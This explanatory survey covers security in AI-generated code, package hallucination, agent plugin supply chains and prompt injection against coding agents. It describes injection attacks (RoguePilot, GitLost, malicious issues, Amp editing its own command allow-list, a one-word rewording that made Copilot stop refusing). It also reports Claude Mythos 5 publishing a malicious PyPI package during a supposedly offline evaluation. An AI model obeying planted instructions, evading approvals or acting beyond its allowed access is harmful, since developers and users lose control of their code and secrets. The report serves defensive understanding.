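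The origin of the tasks seems to matter more. A designed task contains a security problem that its author had in mind and could describe briefly, whereas a task based on a real vulnerability involves a defence that the project's own developers overlooked. Wu and colleagues also favoured hard cases when selecting the public vulnerabilities, preferring large projects and repairs that changed many files and lines.

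The difference shows up even when two benchmarks test the same weakness. Server-side request forgery is the clearest success on CWEval, because every model family tracked over time ends with a lower rate of it than it started with. On LSCBench, agents avoided it in only 2.4% of attempts. Mistakes with the same CWE number can differ a lot in how hard they are to notice. CWEval also tests several weakness types with only one or two tasks each.

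The strictness of the tests may add to the gap. LSCBench has about seven security tests per vulnerability on average, and code must pass all of them. CWEval was also public before most of the tested models existed, so some models may have seen its tasks in training.

The program around the model also affects the results. Endor Labs measured a secure pass rate of 20.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 in Cursor and 14.5% for the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent. GPT-5.5 produced working code on 84.9% of tasks in Cursor and 62.6% in OpenAI's Codex, although its secure pass rates in the two were almost equal.

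None of the four benchmarks samples everyday programming, so none shows what share of ordinary generated code is vulnerable. The rate for a company that mostly requests small, well-described functions is probably closer to the CWEval figure, while LSCBench and SusVibes are more relevant to a company that lets agents extend a large existing product.

### Progress between versions

Scores have improved since the first studies. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of 1,689 programs written by GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, were vulnerable. That figure is now mainly of historical interest because both the models and the tests have changed.

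*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on CWEval to track progress on fixed tasks. The models cover three successive versions of each of seven families. Each model wrote 100 solutions to every task, for a total of 380,800 programs. In every family, the newest leading model had a higher secure pass rate than the oldest.

The researchers focus on the gap between the functional rate and the secure pass rate, which is the share of all programs that work but are insecure. For OpenAI's leading models, the gap fell from 30% to 13%. For Google's, it barely changed and is now 28%, because the secure pass rate rose a lot but the functional rate also rose, from 69% to 94%. The gap can therefore understate progress. Among working programs from Google's models, the insecure share fell from roughly 44% to 30%, a more useful number for someone who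 only ships code that works.

Models still make some mistakes almost as often as they used to. A program should remove line breaks from a user's text before writing it to a log, because otherwise the user can forge log entries. Nearly every model in every family omits this step. The omission matters beyond the program itself because engineers rely on logs to find out what happened. Models also still allow line breaks in the headers of web responses, which lets an attacker control the rest of the response. GPT-5 avoided that mistake in more than half of its working programs, but its successor kept only part of that improvement.

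Newer models also make some mistakes that older ones avoided. For a task that involves searching text, earlier models wrote a plain search. The newest leading models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treat the user's search term as a regular expression, which describes a pattern of text. This makes the search more powerful, but a user can submit a pattern that takes so long to match that it ties up the server. Smaller, cheaper versions of a model can also write less secure code. The small version had a wider gap than the large one in eight of the nine comparisons where the difference was statistically significant.

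Kadam's results suggest that security now improves with general ability. Across 13 current models, scores on programming contests correlate at 0.95 with secure pass rates on CWEval and at 0.97 with those on BaxBench. Models newer than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol will therefore probably score above 25.1% on LSCBench. But models still often write insecure code for real projects. On SusVibes, Kadam found that each leading model passed the functional tests on 38 to 44 percentage points more tasks than the security tests.

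### Reminders and safer defaults

The simplest remedy is to ask for secure code. Wu and colleagues added a sentence to every LSCBench task asking for an implementation that is secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities, then reran four of the agents.

| Agent | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% |
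| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% |

Functional rates changed by no more than about three points. Much of the problem for three of the agents was therefore that they had left out defences they could write. Wu and colleagues conclude from the remaining failures that the models still lack knowledge of secure coding, but for some weaknesses it seems at least as likely that the agents lacked information about the system they were working on. With the reminder, the three agents that improved reached about 50% on memory safety, file handling and deserialisation, but they stayed near the bottom on information exposure and server-side request forgery. A general request for security does not specify which data is confidential or which addresses are off limits. Stating those rules in the specification would probably help more, given how well Ong and Vikati's agents did with stated requirements.

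The wording of a reminder may also matter. Kadam tested a general instruction that named security among other qualities, such as readability and speed. With one attempt per task, the instruction lowered the secure pass rate on CWEval by 1 to 9 points for three of four models and raised it by 11 points for the fourth.

Asking a model whether the code it wrote is secure gives little protection. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, compared models' stated confidence with test results. The models were overconfident, and the mismatch grew when the code belonged to a larger project. The models were older and mostly small, so newer ones may assess their code more accurately.

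Changing the tools can work better than changing the request. On CWEval, Santos de Moura and colleagues found the same kind of YAML mistake as in the Java importer. The Python task supplies an unsafe loader, most solutions use it, and 80% of the working ones are insecure. In JavaScript, where the loader is safe by default, none of the working solutions are insecure. For digital signatures, programs in Go often accept any signing method that the sender names, and 73% of the working solutions are insecure. The Python library requires the programmer to specify a method, and 4% of the working solutions there are insecure. The safer libraries apply Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability to a model, since the easiest way to write the code is also the safe one. A company can do the same by putting its own safe functions where the agent will find them. This only helps with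 defences that fit into a library, which a rule about who may see an invoice usually doesn't.

Using several models might help, because they secure different tasks. In LSCBench, at least one of the six agents wrote secure code for 198 of the 450 tasks (44.0%), compared with 113 for Claude Fable 5 alone. All six wrote secure code for only 19 tasks. But a team would reach 44% only if it always knew which version to pick, and a team without security tests wouldn't know.

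More elaborate techniques have mostly had disappointing results. Kadam compared 29 methods for making generated code more secure with simply generating about four versions and keeping the one that automatic checkers rate best. Twenty-three of the methods produced fewer warnings from a scanner that looks for insecure patterns, but only six had a higher secure pass rate on CWEval. A method can easily remove the pattern a scanner looks for without making the program both safe and functional.

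### Comparison with code written by people

LSCBench and SusVibes cannot show that models write less secure code than people, because people wrote the vulnerable code. On every LSCBench task, the original developers' code worked but failed the security tests, so the developers' secure pass rate is zero by construction, and the agents' rate is higher.

That comparison is unfair to the developers. Suppose people write 1,000 functions and leave a vulnerability in 100 of them, and researchers build a benchmark from those 100. A model that makes as many mistakes as people overall would score about 90% if its mistakes were unrelated to theirs, but zero if it made them in exactly the same places. The score mostly reflects how far a model's mistakes coincide with human ones, and a score of 25% suggests that they coincide a good deal. This may be because some defences are easy for anyone to overlook,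 or because models learned from the code of people who overlooked them.

A fair comparison of human and model code needs tasks that weren't chosen because humans had failed at them. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) collected 787,562 functions written by human programmers from open-source projects in Python, Java and C. They had three models write their own versions from a description of each function, then scanned the human and model code for insecure patterns. In Python and Java, the models' code had more security findings than the human code, and more severe ones. In C, however, the human code had more high-severity findings about memory safety.

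Both results are harder to interpret because the models' functions were about half as long, averaging 6.6 lines in Python compared with 12.8 for people, and 11.4 lines in C compared with 26.4. Improta and colleagues attribute this largely to missing features, such as error handling and input checks. A function that does less offers fewer opportunities for memory mistakes, which may account for some of the models' advantage in C. In Python and Java, the shorter length makes the models' results look worse, because they had more findings in about half as much code. The researchers also did not run the functions to check that they worked.

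The models in this comparison are now old. They include GPT-3.5 for Python and Java and a small open-weight OpenAI model for C. Improta and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks and found security problems in about a third of its solutions. They chose those tasks because earlier code for them had many problems, so the result shows that a stronger model still makes such mistakes, but not that it makes more of them than people do.

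Scanners also miss many weaknesses, whoever wrote the code. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that, in an earlier benchmark, a scanner found the targeted weakness in 18% of Copilot's programs, while manual review found it in 74%. Ong and Vikati ran four scanners on their 12 applications and got no findings, although the applications failed some of the attack tests. A missing ownership check has no telltale pattern for a scanner to detect, and models do worst on unstated policies of this kind. Comparisons based on scanner results therefore leave out much of what one would want to compare.

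Even so, *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (February 2026) states that recent studies "consistently find" more security problems in generated code than in human code. It appeared before Improta and colleagues published their results for C, which are an exception. Kadam describes a study by Asare and colleagues that is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim. They gave Copilot the places in C and C++ code where human developers had introduced vulnerabilities. Copilot reproduced the vulnerability more often than the repair, but less consistently than a human developer would.

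Employers must often choose between an engineer with a model and an engineer without one. Perry and colleagues, whose experiment Kadam also describes, compared people working with and without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe that it was secure. The study used an early assistant, and a better model may well have made the code more secure. It would not necessarily have reduced the overconfidence, because users have less reason to doubt code that works more often.

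## Do models follow the norms for dependencies and secrets?

Language models break the norm for dependencies by naming software packages that do not exist, which people rarely do. They can also put secrets where they don't belong. But many failures with dependencies and secrets come from the tools around the model, or from the people who build and run those tools.

### Pins, inventories and provenance

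A dependency is code that a product uses but someone else maintains, such as a package that creates PDF files. That package usually has dependencies of its own, so a developer who chooses ten packages may install hundreds. Engineers expect each other to know which packages they install, lock each one to an exact version, and verify that they received the code they chose.

Fixing the version is called *pinning*. A version number makes a weak pin, because a publisher can sometimes attach the same number to different code. A hash, a short string calculated from the code, is stronger because it changes when the code does. A lock file lists the version and hash of every package in a project, including the indirect ones. According to *ZitPit* (2026), GitHub advises pinning outside components of automated builds to hashes, since a reference that can change is most dangerous where automation is strongest.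 The maintainers of one GitHub project first made their update tool wait three days before picking up new releases, then pinned these components to hashes. The wait helps because a hijacked release may be online for only minutes or hours.

A *software bill of materials* lists the components of a finished product, so that a company can quickly check whether a newly announced vulnerability affects the product. *Build provenance* is a record of the source code and build system that produced a file. The SLSA framework (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades provenance by level. The lowest level requires only that the record exist, and higher levels require a hosted build service to sign it and to resist tampering. None of this shows that a package is harmless, since a malicious package can have a correct hash, an entry in the bill of materials and genuine provenance.

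### Packages that do not exist

Suppose the shop asks a model for code that turns invoices into PDF files. The model generates the name of the package the code will use like any other text, without checking the registry, the public site that supplies packages. Package names tend to combine a few familiar words, so an unpublished name can be as probable as a real one. Researchers call a made-up name like this a package hallucination.

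Some hallucinations have a more specific origin. Python developers install the library Beautiful Soup under the name beautifulsoup4, but in their code they refer to it as bs4. A model that has mostly seen a library's second name may offer it as the name to install. (Beautiful Soup's developer also holds the name bs4 in the registry, which keeps others from using it.)

An invented package name usually causes only an error message. However, anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI, the main Python registry, or npm, its JavaScript counterpart, and neither reviews first uploads. An attacker can therefore register a name that models tend to invent and publish malicious code under it, an attack known as *slopsquatting*. Anyone who later gets the same suggestion and follows it will install that code.

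Coding agents are better at correcting a wrong package name when the mistake is harmless. If the package doesn't exist, the installation fails, and the agent sees the error and tries something else. If an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds, so no error prompts the agent to correct it. The attacker's code may then run in the agent's own environment, as *PackMonitor* (2026) points out, and from there it can steal data or spread to other systems.

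### How often models invent names

In 2025, Spracklen and colleagues published the first large study of how often models name packages that do not exist. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024, so the results are now dated. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in April and collected 199,840 answers. In November, Churilov checked the package names in the answers against the live registries, using two methods in two rounds. A name counted as invented only if no package with that name existed when the model produced it.

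| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Share of answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

GPT-5.4-mini looks better in the last column partly because it returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts. About 3.1% of its remaining answers contained an invented name. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, no longer stands out from the others. But the best result is almost the same as the best from 2024 (3.59%), so two years of general progress had done little to reduce this problem.

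Churilov did not test more recent models or agents that can search a registry before they choose, and both may do better. But the prompts have been public since January 2025, and a model that saw them in training could score better than it would on new questions. For smaller models that run on a developer's own machine, *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) found that the rate of invented names was 0 to 10% on routine tasks and 40 to 73% on prompts designed to provoke them.

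All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of these names could therefore target customers of several AI companies, although the registries' rules prevent attackers from registering some of the names. Churilov suggests that the models learned the same informal names from the same tutorials and posts. If so, no single company can remove the problem by retraining its own model.

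Attackers do not yet seem to be exploiting invented package names on a large scale. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 appeared in the registries within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov's list of shared names was public by mistake for most of that time, but the names on it were registered no more often than the others. The comparison was too small to detect an increase of less than roughly tenfold. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed as malware.

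A malicious package can do harm soon after it is published. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) recounts an accident that Anthropic disclosed in July. During a security evaluation that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, Claude Mythos 5 found instructions naming a Python package that did not exist, and published a malicious package under that name on PyPI. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. At least one was a security company's scanner, so the count is weak evidence of how many developers would have installed the package.

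### Packages that exist but should not be there

The obvious defence is to look up each package name. Raj and Sahu's detector starts by checking whether the package is on PyPI, and *PackMonitor* proposes blocking invalid names while the model is still generating. Both stop working once an attacker registers the name, because the lookup then finds a package. Raj and Sahu therefore added a second check that estimates from a package's name and registry entry whether it is suspicious. They trained a classifier on ten features for this, but a handwritten rule with two features did just as well.

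A coding assistant can also recommend a real package that is malicious. According to Trent, the security company Mandiant reported in September that an attacker had taken over an active session with a coding assistant at a software company. The assistant recommended a PyPI package that contained malware. After someone installed it, the malware collected access tokens and source code, and the attacker then released a worm that spread through about 100 of the company's internal repositories. An internal registry that supplies only approved packages would probably have stopped the installation.

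A model may also recommend an old release whose vulnerabilities became public after the model's training ended, because it learned version numbers from text written before then. Tencent (2026), which offers a tool that checks an agent's choices before the agent acts on them, calls such risks "ghost dependencies" and found them throughout real work with coding agents. An ordinary scanner can help by comparing a lock file with a database of known vulnerabilities.

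The scanner depends on vendors to report their flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that Anomaly, which makes the popular coding agent OpenCode, released a fix for a flaw in September without a CVE number or an advisory, so scanners had no entry to match. The flaw let a hostile server run code on some developers' Windows machines. The researchers who found it said the crucial part of the fix was an update to one of OpenCode's own dependencies.

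### Plugins, skills and tool servers

Agents have their own supply chain, which includes skills, tool servers and plugins. *The Next AI Supply Chain Risk* (Janus and Simpson, 2026) describes a *skill* as a shareable set of instructions for an agent, and many skills include scripts. A *tool server* connects the agent to another system, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A *plugin* can bundle skills and tool servers. OpenAI, Microsoft and three other companies published a common format for these bundles in August, according to *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026).

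An agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions, so a malicious skill can work without the agent making a mistake in the usual sense. Vaughan cites a test in which 2,826 malicious skill files succeeded about 96% of the time against Google's Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% of the time against Qwen Code. Malicious skills seem to be rare among available skills. Trent cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 (about 0.16%) as malicious. The security company Snyk found at least one critical issue in 13.4% of the skills it examined, but that figure includes careless errors, such as exposed passwords, as well as malice.

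Reviewing a skill before installation gives limited protection if the skill sends the agent to a web page, because someone can rewrite the page after the review, as The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* points out. Plugins may also change after installation. In the setup Red Hat (2026) describes for Claude Code plugins, updates have no pin or hash, and reinstalling a plugin fetches whatever its repository contains at that moment. The plugin runs with all the user's permissions. Open-source developers took about fifteen years to establish controls such as signing and provenance, and SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain* argues that the agent ecosystem started without them.

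Pinning a tool server to an exact version may not pin its dependencies. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports that James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found such a case on an administrator's workstation. The configuration named one exact release of a tool server and did not change for five weeks. In that time, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, and 23 of its 69 packages changed version, including the one that handles cryptography. The launcher used the pinned release but ignored its lock file, so it selected dependency versions again whenever it rebuilt the installation. The tool servers on that machine connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall.

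Of 35 tool servers that Corelight reviewed, 23 had recommended installation methods with a similar weakness. Corelight then installed five servers strictly from their lock files and started them 457 times over two weeks. The packages matched the original list every time. However, locked packages get old. In one of the five servers, 40 packages were older than those the launcher would have fetched, and some of those 40 mattered for security. Someone therefore has to review and update the locked versions, work that automatic updates were meant to save.

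### A pin that nobody checked

On 17 September 2026, researchers at the security company AIR disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw affecting Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Marketplaces for these agents' plugins followed the right norm by reviewing a plugin's code and pinning the plugin to the hash of the reviewed snapshot. The agents requested that snapshot but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report that it had successfully installed the pinned version.

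Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the replacement could reach an already installed plugin without the user doing anything. Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026) describes the fix as one line that makes the agent check which snapshot it has and stop unless that snapshot matches the pin.

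AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents, but Microsoft had not fixed Copilot by the time of the disclosure. ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub, which Microsoft owns, said its own hosting service blocks the trick, and that the researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins hosted elsewhere. Google was retiring Gemini CLI and decided not to fix it.

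The fault was in conventional code that the vendors wrote around the language models, and the models themselves played no part. A marketplace could not fully make up for this fault because the check has to happen on the user's machine. AIR demonstrated working attacks on all four agents, but its estimates of how far such attacks could spread are less certain. For example, it says its own test plugin reached more than 26,000 agents. The Next Web notes that this figure comes from AIR alone, and AIR sells a marketplace for vetted plugins.

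### Secrets in code

Engineers keep passwords and access keys out of source code because anyone who can read the code can use them. Deleting a key from the code later does not help much, since version control keeps the old copy. The accepted practice is to store keys separately and have the program fetch them when it runs.

A model can break the norm against writing secrets into code by continuing a common pattern, since many public programs and tutorials include passwords directly in the code. If a real key is in the context, copying it into the code may also be the shortest way to make the tests pass. But when an agent's commit (a saved set of changes) contains a key, the developer may have pasted it into the request and asked for that code. A count of leaked keys in such commits therefore reflects the behavior of both developers and models.

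The remedy in both cases is to scan the code for keys before it leaves the developer's machine. Many keys have a recognisable format, so a scanner can find them much more easily than it can find a missing ownership check. If a key has already got out, the owner has to cancel it and issue a new one.

### Code and data sent to a provider

Unless the model runs on the company's own machines, everything in its context goes to a provider's servers. With an agent, this can include files that nobody deliberately sent. If the agent opens a settings file that contains the database password, the password goes to the provider, typically again with each later call in the session. This happens even when everything works as designed. An attacker may also extract the password through prompt injection, or the agent may use it for something nobody intended.

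This violates the norm if the company has not authorised the disclosure. The shop may have a contract that lets the provider process its code, limits how long the provider keeps it and forbids training on it. An employee who pastes customers' invoices into a personal account bypasses that contract, even if nobody at the provider reads them. The model cannot tell from an invoice's text whether the shop authorised the disclosure. The shop can reduce the exposure by keeping real customer data and live passwords out of the folders an agent can read. It could also run a model locally, though the smaller models that fit on its machines may write worse code.

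Intermediaries can also leak secrets. In October, OpenCode confirmed a breach of its Console, a service teams use to share access to models. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the breach exposed keys that users had stored there for their accounts with model providers. Users had to replace those keys even if they had kept them out of their code.

Vendors can also expose their own confidential material. Phoenix Security reports that in March, Anthropic published a version of Claude Code on npm from which anyone could reconstruct the program's source code, more than 512,000 lines. A packaging error caused the exposure. Comparing the package with a list of the files it was supposed to contain would probably have caught the error before release.

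## Can a model keep instructions apart from data?

A language model cannot reliably keep instructions apart from data, because nothing in how it processes text restricts which words it may treat as instructions. Training has taught the best models to ignore most planted instructions, so any one attack is less likely to work, but an attacker can usually try again.

### How databases and processors do it

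Conventional software has had ways to enforce this norm for decades. Suppose the shop's staff look up invoices by typing a customer's name. A carelessly written program pastes the name between two quotation marks in a command in SQL, a database language. In SQL injection, somebody types a name that contains a quotation mark followed by more SQL, and the database treats the mark as the end of the name and runs the rest.

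A parameterised query prevents SQL injection. The programmer writes the command with a gap where the name belongs, and the program sends the command and the name to the database separately. The database determines what the command does before it uses the name, so it can only compare the name with those it has stored, and a name full of SQL matches no customer.

Processors have a similar defence against buffer overflows, in which an attacker sends more data than a program has room for and the excess spills into neighbouring memory. The attacker wants the processor to run the excess as code. The operating system marks each region of memory as writable or executable, but not both, and the processor will not run anything in a writable region, including the bytes the attacker sent. Christodorescu and colleagues note that such attacks are still possible, because an attacker can piece together code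 that was already in the executable regions.

Neither mechanism examines what the input means. Each goes by where the input is, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording it.

### One sequence of tokens

A model receives instructions and data in the same context. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiting system that gives a model an instruction to score a CV, followed by the CV. One candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model complies with the recruiter's instruction because training made compliance a likely continuation of that kind of text, and the candidate's sentence is the same kind of text.

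Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, call this indirect prompt injection because the candidate never deals with the system directly. In direct injection, the attacker types to the model. Natanzi and Tang also distinguish injection from jailbreaking, in which someone gets a model to break its safety policies. An injection can succeed without breaking any safety policy, since approving a CV is ordinary for a recruiting system.

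Developers try to separate instructions from data by enclosing outside text in tags, or by training the model to rank its sources, so that the developer's instructions outrank the user's and both outrank anything a tool returns. These methods help, but the tags are themselves just tokens, and the model must recognise an instruction inside the data before it can rank it. Christodorescu and colleagues list defining the separation precisely as an open research problem. The task is harder for models that accept images and sound, since these can also contain instructions.

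A second model added to detect injections is also vulnerable to them. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a detector that was nearly perfect against existing attacks. However, it reads the suspect text in the same context as its own instructions, so an attacker who knows how it works can write text that influences the detector too.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Specialists often class prompt injection with SQL injection. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) maps it to the CWE entries for SQL and command injection, and to its own entry, CWE-1427. This classification describes the broken norm correctly, because in each case something that should have been data acts as a command.

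David C objects to treating prompt injection as a new SQL injection because it leads people to look for an equivalent of the parameterised query, which he thinks may never exist. Blocking known phrases doesn't work either, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

David C prefers to compare the model to a *confused deputy*, a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into misusing them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check who it is acting for. David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and concludes that developers should assume some injections will succeed and limit the damage with safeguards outside the model. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be a poor fit for it.

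The post also cites the history of SQL injection as a reason for urgency. Attackers have known about the technique since the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had defences. It took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults. David C expects a similar wave of attacks if companies now add models to most of their applications without planning for prompt injection.

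A future model architecture that processed instructions and data separately would help the recruiter, whose model never needs to take instructions from a CV, but it would help much less with a coding agent.

### Instructions an agent should follow

An agent is useful partly because it follows instructions that it finds while working. A developer who asks an agent to get a project running expects it to read the README file, which describes the project and how to set it up, and follow its instructions. An agent also learns to use a tool by reading the tool's documentation.

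Christodorescu and colleagues return to the user who wants a summary of GitLab issue 745. The agent reads the issue, finds that it depends on another one, and summarises both. Text on a web page has changed what the agent does, in a way the user welcomes. The mechanism would have been the same if the page had told the agent to copy the user's private projects to a stranger's server. They distinguish the two cases by the source of the text and the scope of the change it causes.

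A rule never to follow instructions in data would therefore block the useful behaviour along with the attack, and it would still miss some attacks. Tool documentation often includes examples of correct use, and an attacker who writes the documentation can put a harmful value in an example. An agent that copies the example uses that value without following any instruction. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that this problem cannot be fully solved, because a model that acts on data must produce output that reflects it.

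They compare the situation to *dynamic code loading*, in which a program fetches more code while it runs. Browsers do this constantly, since almost every web page brings its own scripts, often from several companies. Fixed rules make this tolerable. The page's owner can list the sources from which scripts may load, and the browser can compare a script's hash with that of the approved version. The browser also limits which data a script from elsewhere can read. Android's designers had the same problem with phone apps, and they discourage apps from loading code this way.

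These rules depend on knowing where a script came from and being able to confine it, and agents mostly can't do either with the text they read. The context has no reliable record of who wrote each sentence, and often only the model's training limits what a sentence can make the agent do. The owner of a web page also decides in advance which scripts the page needs, whereas an agent's user typically makes a vague request and leaves the agent to work out the rest.

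The comparison fits well, though if anything it makes the agents look safer than they are. A browser can keep an untrusted script confined for as long as the page is open. But once an untrusted sentence is in a model's context, it can affect every later token, including those that determine how the user's password is used.

### Eleven attacks and the norms they broke

Christodorescu and colleagues analyse 11 attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products. They consider three principles besides least privilege and complete mediation. *Secure information flow* means that information moves only where the security policy allows. *Tamper resistance* means that outsiders cannot alter the trusted computing base or the policy it enforces. *Human weak link* means that a design must account for people's mistakes.

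All 11 attacks broke secure information flow. The last column of the table lists the other principles each attack broke. It follows the case descriptions, which differ in a few places from the paper's summary.

| Product | What the attacker could do | Other principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Steal private data, such as emails | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, a coding agent (first case) | Open the agent's files to the internet | Least privilege |
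| ChatGPT's macOS app | Receive all the user's later conversations | Tamper resistance |
| Amp, a coding agent | Run commands on the developer's machine | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek's chat service | Take over a user's account | Complete mediation |
| Command-line tools that use models | Manipulate the user's terminal | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator, a browser agent | Copy personal details from a site where the user had logged in | None |
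| Devin (second case) | Obtain stored secrets | Least privilege |
| Cursor, a code editor | Obtain secrets and cloud credentials | Least privilege, complete mediation, tamper resistance |
| Claude Code | Obtain access keys | Least privilege |
| Agents that operate a computer | Run commands through the agent | Least privilege, human weak link |

The researchers chose these cases to show variety, so the counts do not measure how common each failure is. Every attack broke secure information flow, as expected, because an injection is text from an unknown source that directs the agent. The last column shows that another norm also failed in ten of the 11 cases. Engineers could often have enforced that norm without improving the model.

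The agent Amp could edit the file that listed which commands it could run without asking, so an attacker could inject an instruction that made Amp add a command to the list and then run it. If the developers had prevented changes to that file, the attack would have failed even if the model had obeyed the attacker. In Claude Code, Anthropic required a person to approve many commands that can send data out, but mistakenly exempted one. The attack on Cursor worked only if the developer using it had turned off some or all approval requests.

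### Attacks through issues and set-up notes

Several attacks that researchers disclosed in 2026 began where developers routinely accept text from strangers. By design, anyone can open an issue in a public GitHub project. When only people read issues, a malicious one could do little harm.

Orca Security found a flaw called RoguePilot in GitHub Codespaces, which gives developers ready-made workspaces in the cloud. When a developer opened a workspace from an issue, the Copilot assistant automatically received the issue's text as a prompt. An attacker could put instructions in the issue that human readers would not see, so the product treated a stranger's data as a command. The workspace also contained an access token that allowed changes to the project. The product failed at complete mediation because the check confining Copilot to the project's own files missed an indirect route to the token.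 An attacker could obtain the token and take over the project. Microsoft has since patched the flaw, according to The Hacker News. Orca advises vendors to stop automatically prompting agents with text from sources such as issues, and to issue tokens with narrower rights and shorter lives.

In July, Noma Security disclosed GitLost, which affects GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs an agent automatically when something happens in a project. GitHub had described the feature in *Under the hood* (2026) as built with isolation, constrained outputs and comprehensive logging. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), Noma's test workflow could read the organisation's other projects, including private ones, and post public comments. When the researchers opened a public issue that looked like a colleague's routine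 request, the agent fetched a file from a private project and published it. The researchers used only their own projects for the test.

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Copilot refused the planted request when it stood alone, but stopped refusing when one added word made the request look like part of the existing task. One word was enough because the model had only the wording to distinguish an injection from a legitimate continuation of the task.

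The workflow violated least privilege, since answering a public issue does not require access to private projects. Yet Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* points out that the agent acted within its authority. It had permission to read the private file and to post the comment, so a check on each action separately would have approved both. Only a rule about where private information may go would have stopped the leak.

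The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that Noma said no change to the code could fix the flaw and proposed a warning in the documentation instead. GitHub later updated its documentation, but Noma maintains that the underlying design is still vulnerable. Organisations can protect themselves by removing the extra access. David C recommends that a model processing someone's text have no more privileges than that person. A stranger who opens an issue cannot read the private projects, so an agent that reads the stranger's issue shouldn't be able to either.

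Other vendors' agents had similar problems. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports Novee Security's finding that malicious issues could affect Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex when these agents ran as part of a project's automation. The consequences included stolen credentials and unauthorised changes to projects. With Codex, one agent could leave behind a file that manipulated the next. The vendors fixed the flaws, but Novee counted more than 100 public projects with similar configurations. Willison (2026) describes another chain of attacks, which began with an issue's title and reached the production releases of Cline, another coding agent. An agent that only sorted incoming issues had permission to run commands, though it hardly needed that permission for the task.

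A demonstration by Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) is harder to classify. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) asked Claude Code to get an unfamiliar project running. The agent followed the set-up notes, met an error, and ran the command the error message recommended. That command fetched a harmful program from elsewhere and ran it, which gave the researchers control of the machine with all of the developer's permissions. The harmful program was not in any of the project's files, so neither the agent nor a reviewer could have found it by reading them.

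In this case the instructions were within the scope of the task, because the developer had asked for the project to be set up. The only reason for suspicion was their source, which the developer had chosen. A person following the same notes could easily have done the same. The set-up step ran with access to every password on the machine, so it broke the norm of least privilege as much as the separation of data from commands. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show what a set-up command will actually run, including anything it fetches, and advise developers to treat the set-up notes of unfamiliar projects as untrusted code.

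An attack on Claude Code with Opus 5 that became public in August resembled ordinary injection even less. Willison first reported it as prompt injection, with a claimed success rate of 80%, but then agreed with a reader that the model had never followed a malicious instruction and had instead been misled by the files around it.

### How often injection succeeds

Laboratories now measure resistance to prompt injection and publish the results. In July, Anthropic compared models on the security company Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect injection. Schneier (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. They give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

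| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
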